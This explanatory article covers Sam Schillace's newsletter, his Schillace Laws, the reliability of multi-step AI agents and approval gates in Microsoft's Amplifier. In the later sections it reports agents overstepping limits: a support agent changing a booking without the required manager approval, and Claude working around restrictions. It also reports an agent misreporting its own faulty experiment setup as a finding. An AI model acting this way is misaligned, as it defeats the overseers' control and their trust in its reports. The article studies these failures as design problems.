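# Sam Schillace's Sunday Letters on AI agents: reliability, human oversight and expectations

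## Who is Sam Schillace, and what are the Sunday Letters?

Sam Schillace is an American software engineer and Microsoft executive who co-created the program that became Google Docs. He writes *Sunday Letters*, a free Substack newsletter about programming, products and how people respond to new technology. Some of the letters, and much of his other work since 2022, concern AI agents. An agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to generate text in response to a prompt. The model repeatedly calls tools, such as a calendar or a web search, and uses each result to choose its next step towards a goal. Schillace has tried to build agents, and he writes about why they go wrong and how to arrange code and people around the model so that they go wrong less often.

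### From Writely to Microsoft

In 2005 Schillace, Steve Newman and Claudia Carpenter launched Writely, a word processor that ran in a web browser. It began as an experiment with new browser features. Google bought their company, Upstartle, in March 2006 and released its own product based on Writely that October. Schillace still has the first Google Doc in his account, which he and Newman used to test some of the collaboration features. By his count, Google has since rewritten both the interface and the software behind it at least twice.

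A podcast interview from the spring of 2024, Latent Space's *Presenting the AI Engineer World's Fair* (2024), covered his later jobs. He was senior vice president of engineering at Box, which stores and shares files for businesses, then returned to Google to lead Google Maps, and then joined Microsoft, whose Office programs compete with Google Docs. In the interview, he described his background as more mathematics than computer science, and himself as an abstract thinker who likes to boil things down to short sayings. These sayings appear throughout his work on AI.

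Schillace compares AI with his experience of working on Google Docs. Moving documents from the desktop to the web felt to him like a change of category, and he says he had the same feeling when he first saw GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He was right about the web, which explains some of his confidence about AI but isn't evidence that he is right again.

In November 2024, Microsoft's Steve Clayton and Shaw (2024) announced Schillace's book, *No Prize for Pessimism*, in *8080 Books, an imprint of Microsoft, launches* and gave his title as deputy chief technology officer (CTO). Twelve days later, in *AI, Google Docs, and the messiness of innovation*, the journalist Todd Bishop (2024) called him "a deputy CTO", which suggests that he was not the only one. The book's distributor, Simon & Schuster, uses the same title in an undated blurb. None of these sources shows what post he holds in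 late 2026.

### The newsletter

Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, describes the subject of *Sunday Letters* as "How to think like a programmer, letters to my younger self, and system thinking". It lists the newsletter as weekly, with 205 issues, all free. At one a week, that is nearly four years of letters. The audience is small for someone with Schillace's career. In the newsletter on 10 August 2025, he asked why he writes for "the 5K or so of you who read it".

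The archive for the summer of 2025 gives a fair idea of the mixture. Between 15 June and 17 August he published twelve letters, ten of them on a Sunday. One was about how seldom people tell you that your product is bad, another about the wrong of blaming people for their misfortunes. The letters from those weeks that deal with AI, or with what is happening to software, include these:

| Date (2025) | Letter | Subject, from the subtitle |
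|---|---|---|
| 22 June | *We are still professionals* | The future of coding |
| 29 June | *Pixels are free now* | Software going the way of media |
| 6 July | *"bots" are docs, again* | Confusion about how LLMs behave |
| 13 July | *Welcome to the challenge of memory* | Context, and bots as documents |
| 20 July | *The saga of Hatebot* | Feedback loops and memory in LLMs |
| 28 July | *AI might be the fentanyl of parasocial relationships* | "We have bugs…" |
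| 17 August | *Where is all the collaboration in AI?* | A "controversial product theory" |

None of the twelve titles or subtitles contains the word "agent". Agents are one of the newsletter's topics, and the letters mostly discuss them through their parts, such as memory and feedback loops. Some of the ideas predate that summer. Schillace had included "Pixels are free" and "bots are docs" in a list of sayings he recited to Latent Space more than a year earlier, so the letters partly develop what he first noticed while building software.

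Four more letters date from around the beginning of 2026. *Is AI a partner, a tool or a servant?* opens with a visit to students at the University of Michigan. Schillace studied there and goes back every year. *I have seen the compounding teams* is a bonus note for technical readers. *Form doesn't help any more* starts with his father, who cared a great deal about looking like a professional. He opens *Why Not vs. What If*, as reproduced by Reletter, by sorting reactions to anything new into "why not" and "what if", and says that the first is the usual one. The title of his book, which is subtitled *Letters from a Messy Tech Optimist*, makes it fairly clear that he favors "what if".

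### Whose view it is

Schillace writes the letters under his own name, speaking for himself as a practitioner. He told Latent Space that he does not build models and called himself "an app builder." He takes the models that researchers train and tries to make useful things with them. His claims about agents therefore carry the most weight when he reports what happened when his team tried something. Apart from early access, he has no more direct evidence than other heavy users about how the models will develop, so his claims that depend on this carry less weight.

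Schillace also has a stake in the subject, because he works for Microsoft, which sells AI agents. *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, a message to employees from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, names Copilot Tasks, Copilot Cowork and Agent 365 among the company's recent products. It describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks of many steps "with clear user control points". The other places where Schillace has set out his views also have ties to Microsoft. The company's own imprint published his book, and GeekWire, a technology news site, remarked at the time that Microsoft would lack an ordinary publisher's objectivity. The 2024 interview promoted a conference whose presenting sponsor was Microsoft.

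In the same interview, Schillace complained that people were "holding the hands of the model on everything" in virtually every product of the previous year and a half, which an executive interested only in sales would be unlikely to volunteer. His commercial interest is more of a reason to be careful with his forecasts than with his accounts of failure, which go against that interest.

### GPT-4, and the difference between syntax and semantics

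Schillace got access to GPT-4 in September 2022, about six months before the public did. He plays music, and in one of his first experiments he asked for a fiddle tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with ordinary keyboard characters. The model produced one, then changed the key when he asked. He concluded that he was looking at the start of "V2 of the computer industry".

He explained the reaction to Latent Space with a contrast between syntax and semantics. Syntax, in his sense, is the forms that a computer accepts, such as programming languages, file formats, and schemas (fixed layouts of fields). People have always had to translate their descriptions of the world into these forms, work he calls mediation. Semantics is the meaning itself, what someone wants, with all its nuance and vagueness. With a model, a person can state that meaning directly and leave part of the translating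 to the model.

For example, to enter a meeting in a conventional calendar program, somebody has to turn "some time next week, once Priya is back" into a date, a start time, a duration and an e-mail address. A model can produce those four entries from the original sentence. The calendar still needs an exact date, so syntax is still necessary, but the model supplies it instead of a person. Schillace immediately acknowledged that the matter is complicated and that the models have limits.

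Others at Microsoft needed convincing as well. As Schillace heard the story, Bill Gates had called the company's investment in AI a waste and told Kevin Scott, the CTO, to come back when a model could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit. GPT-4 then took the exam against a champion test-taker and beat her. About three weeks later, Schillace had to show Gates what he was building. He began by saying that Gates would have dismissed all of it three weeks earlier, and that Schillace would probably have agreed with him.

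### Semantic Kernel, and what the parts of an agent are

His work at the time included Semantic Kernel, which he built with a small team and Microsoft later released as open-source software. He says he wanted to be able to combine code with inference, which means running a model to get an output. He thought of it as similar to the Unix operating system, where a user chains small commands and each one passes its output to the next. This kind of software is called an orchestrator, which is ordinary code that determines which model call or tool runs next and passes data between them.

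Suppose a user types, "Find half an hour with Priya next week, not too early, to talk about the budget." The orchestrator first puts together the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call. Here it contains the request, today's date, some standing instructions and a description of two tools, one that reads calendars and one that sends invitations. The model cannot look anything up by itself, so it outputs a line of text with a request for the user's and Priya's calendars.

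The orchestrator recognises the line as a request for a tool, runs the lookup, adds the free slots to the context and calls the model again. This time the model returns Tuesday at half past ten, with a short message about the budget, and the orchestrator sends the invitation. If Priya declines, the orchestrator adds her reply to the context for a third call, and the model suggests another time.

This is a multi-step system because the output of one model call feeds later calls or actions. It is also an agent because the model chooses each step based on the last result. If a programmer had instead fixed the order in advance (read the calendars, pick a slot, send the invitation) and used the model only to interpret "not too early" and word the message, it would still be a multi-step system, but not an agent in the sense used here. Much of Schillace's writing is about designs that fall between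 these two, and how much a builder can safely let the model decide.

The example also shows why he writes so much about memory. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If the user mentioned last month that Priya never works on Fridays, the remark helps only if the software stored it and now puts it back into the context. An agent's memory is this stored text, and somebody has to decide what to keep and when to bring it back.

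After Semantic Kernel, the team worked on an internal project named the "infinite chatbot", which retrieved stored documents to inform its answers, and then experimented with several agents working together with some autonomy. Much of what Schillace writes about failure comes from those experiments. He has since contributed to Amplifier, an open-source Microsoft agent project.

### The nine Schillace Laws

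Through the autumn and winter of 2022 Schillace's team kept building things with GPT-4 to learn how it worked, and he wrote down what they found. He had in mind something like *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley's collection of essays on the craft of programming. He says that a designer who works with him stuck his name on the results, and that as a modest person he is not sure how he feels about it, though he believes all of them. The list appeared in Microsoft's *Early Lessons From GPT-4* (2023), a post of 23 March, nine days after GPT-4's public release. In short form, the Schillace Laws are:

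1. Leave to the model whatever it can do, because models will get better and code will not.
2. Trade leverage (how much work you get for each instruction) for precision, and use interaction to soften the loss.
3. Use code for syntax and process, and models for semantics and intent.
4. A system is as brittle as its most brittle part.
5. "Ask Smart to Get Smart."
6. Treat uncertainty as an exception throw, the programmer's term for a signal that interrupts the normal run of a program so that something else can deal with the problem.
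7. Text is the universal wire protocol, or common format in which the parts of a system exchange data.
8. What is hard for you is hard for the model.
9. Beware "pareidolia of consciousness", seeing a mind in the model as one sees faces in clouds; and you can use the model against itself.

These are rules of thumb from a few months' work with one early model. Microsoft illustrated them with a worked example in which a program has to get correctly formatted data out of GPT-4, but offered no measurements to support them. The company also included them in Semantic Kernel's documentation and in a free LinkedIn Learning course, which gave them wider exposure than the newsletter has.

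By the spring of 2024, Schillace had another saying in addition to those on the list, "Think with the model, plan with code". He told Latent Space that his team had learned this from trying to keep agents working on longer tasks. When the agents planned for themselves, they got lost or stuck in loops.

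## Why do systems of many model calls break, and what can agents do reliably?

Two of Schillace's Laws are relevant to why his team's agents got lost. Law 4 is that a system is as brittle as its most brittle part, and Law 8 is that what is hard for you is hard for the model. These laws might describe multi-step systems in general, or only the weaknesses of GPT-4.

### Which part is brittle

A brittle program works until something slightly unexpected reaches it, and then fails outright. Law 4 warns about this brittleness. According to Microsoft's *Schillace Laws of Semantic AI*, a longer commentary on the list, the law "goes for either kind of code", meaning both the prompts that direct the unpredictable model and the conventional software around them. Its practical advice for the conventional software is that programmers should hard-code nothing they don't have to, and put as much of the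 reasoning as they can into the prompts.

Suppose the orchestrator in the calendar example accepts a start time only in the form "10:30". The model returns "half past ten", which a human assistant would understand, and the program stops. You could blame either the model or the orchestrator. But if the programmer has also fixed every meeting at thirty minutes, a user can't book an hour-long one, however good the model is.

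A year after the Laws came out, Schillace told Latent Space about a program he had written that doesn't fit easily with the advice to keep code to a minimum. The small program generated school textbooks, with the order of the work fixed in code, and he called it both "super reliable" and "super brittle". It always produced a textbook but could never produce a cookbook or a novel. A brittle program fails on requests outside its range, while an unreliable one fails at the job it was built for. Hard-coding makes a program more reliable by narrowing its range. Microsoft's commentary on Law 4 is mostly a warning about narrow range, whereas the agents that got lost had a wide range but weren't reliable.

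### Why he breaks tasks into pieces

Law 8 is more directly about reliability. Running a model was expensive when Schillace gave the interview, and he saw people trying to do everything in one call by repeatedly adjusting the prompt. He preferred to ask how he would solve the problem himself and divide the program the same way. He thought this worked even though the model is "absolutely not a human being".

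His example came from trying to reproduce a test in Google's work on ReAct, a method in which a model reasons in words before it acts. The question was what year the author of a certain book had lived in a certain country, and the answer was 2000. GPT-4 answered correctly, but always in a paragraph of reasoning. Schillace wanted only the year, as input for the next module in the chain, and no wording of the prompt produced it. He concluded that the model can reason only by generating text, so a prompt that rules out the paragraph also rules out the reasoning. He let the model write its paragraph, then used a second prompt to extract the answer. By his account, this worked every time. Microsoft explains that the second task is much easier because even someone who knew nothing about the subject could find the answer in the paragraph.

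Each extra call can also fail, so splitting a task helps only if the pieces are much easier than the whole. Replacing one call that succeeds 80% of the time with two that each succeed 95% of the time raises the overall success rate to about 90%. If the two calls each succeeded only 89% of the time, the overall rate would be 79%, no better than the single call.

### The arithmetic of many steps

The same multiplication explains why long chains are fragile. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that twenty steps all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This is an illustration and not a measurement of any agent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same assumptions to work out how long a model can go before its chance of a perfect run drops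 below a chosen level. The answer is the logarithm of that level divided by the logarithm of the accuracy per step, rounded up. For a level of one half, it comes out like this:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that 20 steps all succeed | Step at which a perfect run becomes less likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7th |
| 95% | 36% | 14th |
| 99% | 82% | 69th |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693rd |

The last two rows contain the paper's main argument. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the likely run ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

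A builder can get much of the same benefit without a better model. If checks catch and repair four-fifths of the errors in the 95% case, only 1% of steps still go wrong, and the chance of twenty good steps rises from 36% to about 82%. Schillace described a check of this kind in 2023, when Microsoft asked him how to get valid JSON, a common data format, out of GPT-4. The software runs the output through an ordinary JSON parser, a program that reads the format. If the parser reports an error, the software sends the error and the faulty text back to the model, and repeats this until the parser accepts the result. The parser will catch every missing bracket but not a meeting entered on the wrong day, so the size of the improvement depends on what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

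The calculation also assumes that one mistake makes the whole task fail, which often isn't true. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the line. Twenty such mistakes only take time to fix, so the step errors don't multiply. Sinha and colleagues accept this point. They left self-correction out of their formula, but consider it promising for tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. The multiplication is most accurate for errors that nobody notices or can undo. An agent can correct a draft invitation any number of times, but it can't undo sending the budget to the wrong Priya.

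Schillace's textbook program made about a thousand calls to the model, and he says that you always get a textbook. Even if each call succeeded 99.9% of the time, a thousand dependent steps would all succeed only 37% of the time. Presumably most of the calls didn't depend on one another, so a poor lesson in the third chapter did no harm to the ninth. And by "reliable" he meant that the program produced a complete textbook, which is much easier than producing one with no mistakes.

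### Noise, oversight and memory

Arithmetic explains only part of the trouble. Schillace distinguishes the random variation in a model's output from the model's weakness at overseeing its own work, and thinks the variation does most damage through that weakness. Models are stochastic, meaning that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and they make things up when information is missing. This is often tolerable in a single answer. A programmer can also reduce the variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero, as Schillace suggested for the JSON problem.

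In a long task the model may also have to keep track of the plan, judge how far it has got and decide what to do next. Schillace calls this metacognition, and told Latent Space that "metacognition is susceptible to stochasticity". An odd word in an invitation affects only that invitation, but if the model wrongly concludes that the invitation has already been sent, every later step builds on the mistake. This is why he says that the model is good at thinking and bad at planning. Setting the temperature to zero would only partly help, because a model can make the same bad judgement every time.

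Schillace compares a conversation with a model to claymation, in which a series of still pictures makes clay figures appear to move. The calls to a model are just as separate, so the system relies heavily on memory, which he said can fail in several ways. The software may not find something the model needs, and the model then invents it. The software may also retrieve irrelevant information. If a naive program saves everything, near-identical memories pile up and clog the system. After a year of arranging meetings, an agent might have forty notes that Priya likes mornings and one, easily missed, that she has moved to another time zone.

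Memory can also feed an agent's output back into its input. When Schillace's team let several agents work together without supervision, some got stuck complimenting each other. Others became, in his words, "quote unquote frustrated" and went on strike. The compliments probably continued because one agent's praise entered the other's context, the other replied in the same tone, and that reply went back to the first, with nothing in the loop to return them to the task.

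These anecdotes come from experiments with the models of 2023 and early 2024, and he gave no count of how often such loops occurred. Schillace (2025) was still concerned with such problems that July. He followed *"bots" are docs, again* with *Welcome to the challenge of memory* and *The saga of Hatebot*, which is about the "dangers" of feedback loops and memory.

### A test with the plan supplied

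If models fail because they plan badly, an agent should do well when given a plan. Sinha and colleagues came close to testing this with an experiment. They gave the model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan, and all the information it needed was already in the context.

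The first models tested were open ones with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a correct total within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so accuracy on each turn was falling as the task went on.

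To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, so length alone did some harm, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. The researchers found the same effect in more realistic tests of agents, including one in which the agent shops on a website.

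This undermines the simple arithmetic, because the steps aren't independent and a chain can do worse than the 36% in the illustration. It is also the closest thing to a measurement of Schillace's feedback loops. His agents repeated compliments and these models repeated errors, but both seem to have continued in the style of the text already in their context.

But the effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at the hundredth turn with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. The researchers suggest that the training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text, or that the models may benefit because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old history also helped the models that don't think, but telling them to check their own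 answers didn't fully solve the problem. So Schillace was right that what goes back into the context matters a great deal, but some of what he saw was probably specific to the models of the time.

Thinking also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't manage more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The researchers point out that success at such a task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since a real agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans.

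The experiment shows that supplying a plan is not enough when the model still has to carry out every step. It doesn't quite refute the idea that models think well and plan badly, because under Law 3, keeping a running total is a job for code, and Schillace would presumably never have asked a model to do it. The result also shows a limit of Law 8. Adding small numbers from a list is tedious for a person but not hard, and people usually get better at it with practice. A task that is hard for you may well be hard for the model, but you can't safely assume the model will do well at tasks you find easy.

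### Six models at Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on tasks closer to a real job than adding up numbers. It gave them work its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described the first round that October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, somebody still has to find and fix each mistake, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

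In November Epoch tested six models again, this time including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although those two led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

An agent can undo a mistake only if it notices it, and Hong and colleagues describe a case from the October round in which the agent did not. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a budget of tokens (the units of text a model generates), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra could easily have raised the budget and started again, but it presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. No single step was especially hard, and the evidence of the mistake was in the agent's own results. This is much closer to Schillace's complaint about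 metacognition than to the slow accumulation of small errors, and the model is more than three years newer than the one he first complained about.

In the October results, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment or for picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. But it could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch removed basic charts from the evaluation and now partly automates making them in its daily work.

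## Where should code and people stand around the model?

Schillace's remedy for a model that plans badly is Law 3, under which code holds the plan and the model handles the meaning. He discusses people's role in Laws 2 and 6, not in Law 3 or his later slogan, "Think with the model, plan with code".

### The textbook program

His fullest example is the program that writes school textbooks, which is about 200 lines of Python with six very short prompts. A user gives it one sentence, such as a request for ninth-grade US history. The model identifies the subject and school level, which Schillace told Latent Space would have been almost impossible three years earlier. Given another prompt, the model decides the curriculum for a full year. The program breaks the curriculum into chapters and has the model write the lessons and lesson plans. It also produces a table of contents and a teacher's guide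 with the answers to all the questions.

The code needs no history in it. It fixes the order of the work and carries text from one call to the next. The model makes one large planning decision, the curriculum, which the code then works through as a list. An ordinary loop can count chapters, so the model never has to judge whether it has finished the sixth, the kind of judgment Schillace found it bad at. He calls this arrangement a "code exoskeleton" and says it keeps the model from drifting and makes the program less dependent on memory.

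Putting a process into code requires someone who knows the steps beforehand. Schillace could do it for writing a textbook because he could describe how to write one. The products he saw getting the most out of models in 2024, in sales support for example, had builders who had done the same for their own field. Microsoft makes a similar argument for Conductor, its open-source tool for coordinating several agents. It says that letting a model act as the orchestrator suits exploratory tasks, but adds cost, delay and unpredictability when the structure of the work is already known. Two opinions from one company aren't independent evidence, but the reasoning holds up without them. If the next step is always the same, asking a model to choose it adds a chance of error and no benefit.

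The drawback is that a programmer has to build a new exoskeleton for every kind of job. To avoid this, Schillace proposed letting the model plan after all, but keeping the plan short. If a task needs 100,000 lines of code and the model generates them afresh each time, random errors will make the result unreliable. He would rather have the model write a plan of 10 or 20 lines, which a separate program carries out by calling code that already works. For the calendar request, the plan might have three lines that read both calendars, choose a slot and send the invitation. The model could still put the lines in the wrong order, but it couldn't introduce a bug into the code that sends the mail. He called this a robust system "for now" and expected better models to write better plans with the same building blocks.

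### Text between the parts

The parts of such a system also need a common format, which under Law 7 is text. When one of the podcast's hosts questioned this law because newer models could also handle images, Schillace said he wouldn't defend it entirely, and that he had no such models when he wrote it. He now expected something like Unix, with some pipes for text and others for binary data. He also pointed out that "text" had never meant only English, and mentioned TypeChat, a tool that gets a model to return correctly structured output. So his "text" includes formats with strict rules. In August 2025 he published a letter called *Schemas are a hack*, with the milder subtitle "well, at least an optimization". Software such as a calendar still needs structured input, with the date in the right field.

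Law 5, "Ask Smart to Get Smart", concerns the text that goes into the model. Schillace compares GPT-4 to someone who has spent centuries reading every available book, and says a prompt directs its attention to one region of an enormous space. A simplistic question directs it to a simplistic region. This is an untested analogy, but a usable one. A prompt for "a lesson on the Civil War" will probably produce something blander than a prompt for a lesson in which pupils compare letters from two soldiers. The second prompt is still short, but writing it requires some knowledge of teaching.

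### When to stop and ask

Producing a year's textbook from one sentence gives the teacher a lot of leverage, but it leaves open whether the course should begin in 1492 or 1776. The teacher could write a page of instructions, trading leverage for precision, or the program could show a draft curriculum for the teacher to correct. The second option is the interaction in Law 2, where the user starts with a short request and supplies only the details that turn out to matter.

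Law 6 covers when to interact with the user, and it treats uncertainty as an exception. If the address book contains two Priyas, the model should signal uncertainty, and the orchestrator should ask the user which one to invite.

Some exceptions don't need a person. In Microsoft's illustration of Law 6, for example, JSON errors go back to the model. A sensible design would interrupt someone only for questions that neither code nor another model call can settle, such as which Priya the user meant.

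But something has to throw the exception, and a model may not detect its own uncertainty. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty set-up for a finding and gave no signal that anything needed checking.

A model may carry on even when a rule makes it clear that it should stop. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a support agent asked to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the agent's model, Qwen3.8-27B, made the change anyway and refunded money. Twenty attempts at one task don't tell us how often agents in general do this, but they show that a written policy doesn't guarantee that an agent will wait for approval.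 If the stop matters, code has to enforce it. The function that changes bookings should not run until the system has a manager's approval on record.

### Using the model against itself

Law 9 warns against seeing a mind in the model, and adds that "the model can be used against itself". These points fit together because each call to the model is separate. The orchestrator can start a fresh call that contains only the draft and an instruction to find faults, so the model, unlike an author reviewing her own book, reviews the draft without the conversation that led to it. Sinha and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to expect this to help, because earlier mistakes in the context made many models more likely to make new ones.

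A fresh call is less useful for review the more it shares with the call it checks. Suppose a stored memory gives Priya's old time zone. If the orchestrator supplies that memory to both the call that writes the invitation and the call that reviews it, the review will miss the error. Keeping the contexts separate solves that problem, but calls to the same model still share any gaps that come from its training.

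Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten drafts in a hundred contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. One review leaves two bad drafts, and a second leaves fewer than one if its misses are independent of the first's. Now suppose the reviewer is a model that can never recognize five of those ten errors and catches 80% of the others. One review leaves six bad drafts, and a second still leaves just over five. After the first round or so, a different kind of check, such as a test that runs the program or a person who knows the subject, is worth more than another call to the same model.

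Schillace's team has built such reviewers for Amplifier. *Cranky Old Sam* describes how his engineers made a "crusty old engineer" agent to criticize designs as a seasoned and slightly jaded systems engineer would. It looks for bad patterns more than for bugs. Schillace thought the engineers made things too complicated, so he made a second agent that cares only about simplicity, and named it after himself. A narrow brief like this may lead the model to raise objections that it would miss if asked for a general review, though it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. His evidence is that colleagues told him a week later that it worked, partly, he gathered, because it was amusing. He allows that it may have been "a lucky bounce".

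### One recipe, from request to result

Amplifier's recipes combine most of these ideas. A recipe is a text file that lists the steps of a job in order, and the software runs them. According to *Recipes & Workflows* (2026), Schillace made only one of the 74 commits, or recorded changes, to the recipe software between mid-December 2025 and late January 2026, while Brian Krabach made 68. The recipes are therefore better evidence of how his colleagues work than of Schillace's own designs.

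A sample recipe in the same presentation reviews code and then deploys it (puts it into use). The user asks Amplifier to run the recipe on a file. Amplifier starts an agent called the explorer, tells it to analyze the changes in that file, and stores its answer as "analysis". It then starts another agent, the zen-architect, with the stored analysis in its prompt, and tells it to review the quality of the code. At the approval gate, Amplifier displays "Review complete. Deploy?" and waits. If the user agrees, an ordinary command deploys the file with no model involved.

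The models read and judge, the recipe fixes the order, and a person makes the one decision that has outside effects. The software also saves a checkpoint after every step. If the user's laptop shuts down during the review, the recipe can resume from the last checkpoint with the analysis intact. Microsoft's *Amplifier Recipes Bundle* explains that a saved session holds the recipe and the outputs so far, and that the software deletes it after seven days unless the user changes the setting. Checkpoints protect against interruptions but not errors, because the software saves the analysis whether or not it is correct.

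This recipe has a weakness, which is that the software stores the architect's review but doesn't use it in any later step or include it in the gate's message. If the architect judged the code dangerous, the software would still show the prompt to deploy, and only a user who had read the review would know to refuse. A sample on a slide doesn't have to be a finished product, but this one shows how easily people can end up approving a step without checking it.

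Microsoft has a better one for upgrading dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. One agent writes a plan, the gate asks the user to review it, and the next agent receives the text the user approved. That agent could still depart from the plan, but at least the user has consented to something specific. *Creating Custom Recipes* adds a time limit to the gate in a recipe for moving a database and sets the default answer to "deny", so the move is not approved if nobody responds in time.

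Larger jobs have more reviewers. *The Invisible Team* (2026) describes a "Superpowers" workflow in which agents take software from brainstorming through a written plan to execution and verification, with two approval gates. In Microsoft's *amplifier-bundle-superpowers*, one agent writes and tests the code for each task in the plan, another checks it against the specification, and a third reviews its quality. The review loops stop after at most three rounds. This cap prevents endless exchanges like the one in which Schillace's early agents complimented each other, and a model that has missed the same fault three times is unlikely to find it on a fourth look. But work that reaches the cap can still be bad, so somebody needs to check it.

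Amplifier also keeps its agents' contexts separate. A specialist agent may read twenty files and tens of thousands of tokens, then return a summary of about 500 tokens to the main session. The target is a forty-to-one reduction. This separation keeps the main context uncluttered and limits how far one agent's mistakes can spread. But the main session can't detect a problem that the specialist leaves out of its summary.

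### When the fixed part is the weak part

Moving the process into code makes it repeatable, but any step its author forgot is then missed on every run. *PR Review Recipes* (2026) gives an example from Amplifier itself. The team had a recipe that reviewed proposed changes to the project's command-line program. A routine change passed every check and the team accepted it, but the program failed as soon as users tried to start a session. The recipe had checked the code's formatting and data types and confirmed that the program could print its help text and version number, but it had never started a session.

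The team rewrote the recipe so that it installs the changed program in an isolated environment, starts real sessions and uses real tools. When they ran the new version on the change that had slipped through, both its code analysis and its live test found the fault. This account comes from the project itself, and nobody has checked its timeline against the commit history. The mistake is an ordinary one, though, and a better model wouldn't have prevented it, because the original recipe didn't include the right test.

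Recipes can also contain plain errors. *Recipe Validation Pipeline* (2026) reports that before March 2026, an undefined variable or a wrong agent name triggered no warning until somebody ran the recipe from end to end. Schillace's Law 4, that a system is as brittle as its most brittle part, therefore also applies to the code around the model.

### What approval costs

Every gate makes somebody wait. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the blogger apenwarr (2026) puts the delay at tenfold per layer, so two layers would turn an hour's work into a hundred hours. Amplifier's gates should cause much less delay when the person who started the recipe is at the keyboard, and much more when the answer has to come from another department. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that many engineering teams have kept old approval gates and reviews that hold back the gains from coding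 agents. Anthropic sells such an agent, but the claim is plausible because agents can produce changes faster than people can read them.

Someone who has approved forty sound plans in a row has little reason to study the next one and will probably read it less carefully. The approval step then adds delay without adding much safety. Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, writes in *From One to Many* that when people generate content without engaging deeply with it, the burden moves downstream. Similarly, approving a plan without reading it leaves whoever uses the result to find any mistakes.

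Schillace's own work shows when light oversight is reasonable. He made Cranky Old Sam with three prompts. He first asked for something like the crusty engineer but for simplicity, and the agent did some research and returned a design. He then approved the design and answered a question about its structure by telling the agent to do whatever the team had done last time. Finally, he told it to create a private repository and share it with a colleague. Afterward he forgot about the project, including whether he had finished it. That was enough oversight for an in-house critic that its users can ignore, but approving a deployment just as quickly would have made the deployment gate pointless.

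This suggests having few approval gates, putting them just before actions that are hard to undo, and showing people exactly what they are approving. *Recipes & Workflows* recommends gates before deployments and destructive operations, which is about right. More gates would bring back the hand-holding that Schillace complained about in 2024.

### Whose loop, and whose approval

Early in 2026, Schillace asked in the title of a letter whether AI is a partner, a tool or a servant. His examples suggest different answers. In the textbook program, the model is a component that code calls a thousand times. The agent that designed Cranky Old Sam was closer to a junior colleague, since it did the research on its own and returned with a question. In both cases, Schillace set the aim and could throw away the result.

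In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the programmer Jon Udell objected to the phrase "human in the loop" because it "cedes authority to the machines". He would prefer to say that people have a loop of their own and invite agents into it. The wording matters if it leads a team to start from its existing way of working and ask which steps to give to an agent. If the team starts from the agent instead and looks for a place to fit in a person, that person's only job may be to press "approve".

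Most of these designs also assume one person per agent. Schillace wrote about groups in August 2025 in *Where is all the collaboration in AI?* That summer the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly was asking much the same question, and announced a public conversation with Schillace and his two Writely co-founders for 26 August. His *People Work in Teams, AI Assistants in Silos* argues that people can share what an AI tool produces but can rarely work with it together, as they can in a Google Doc. Steve Newman, one of the co-founders, told O'Reilly that an AI shared by a group should have access to the data relevant to that group.

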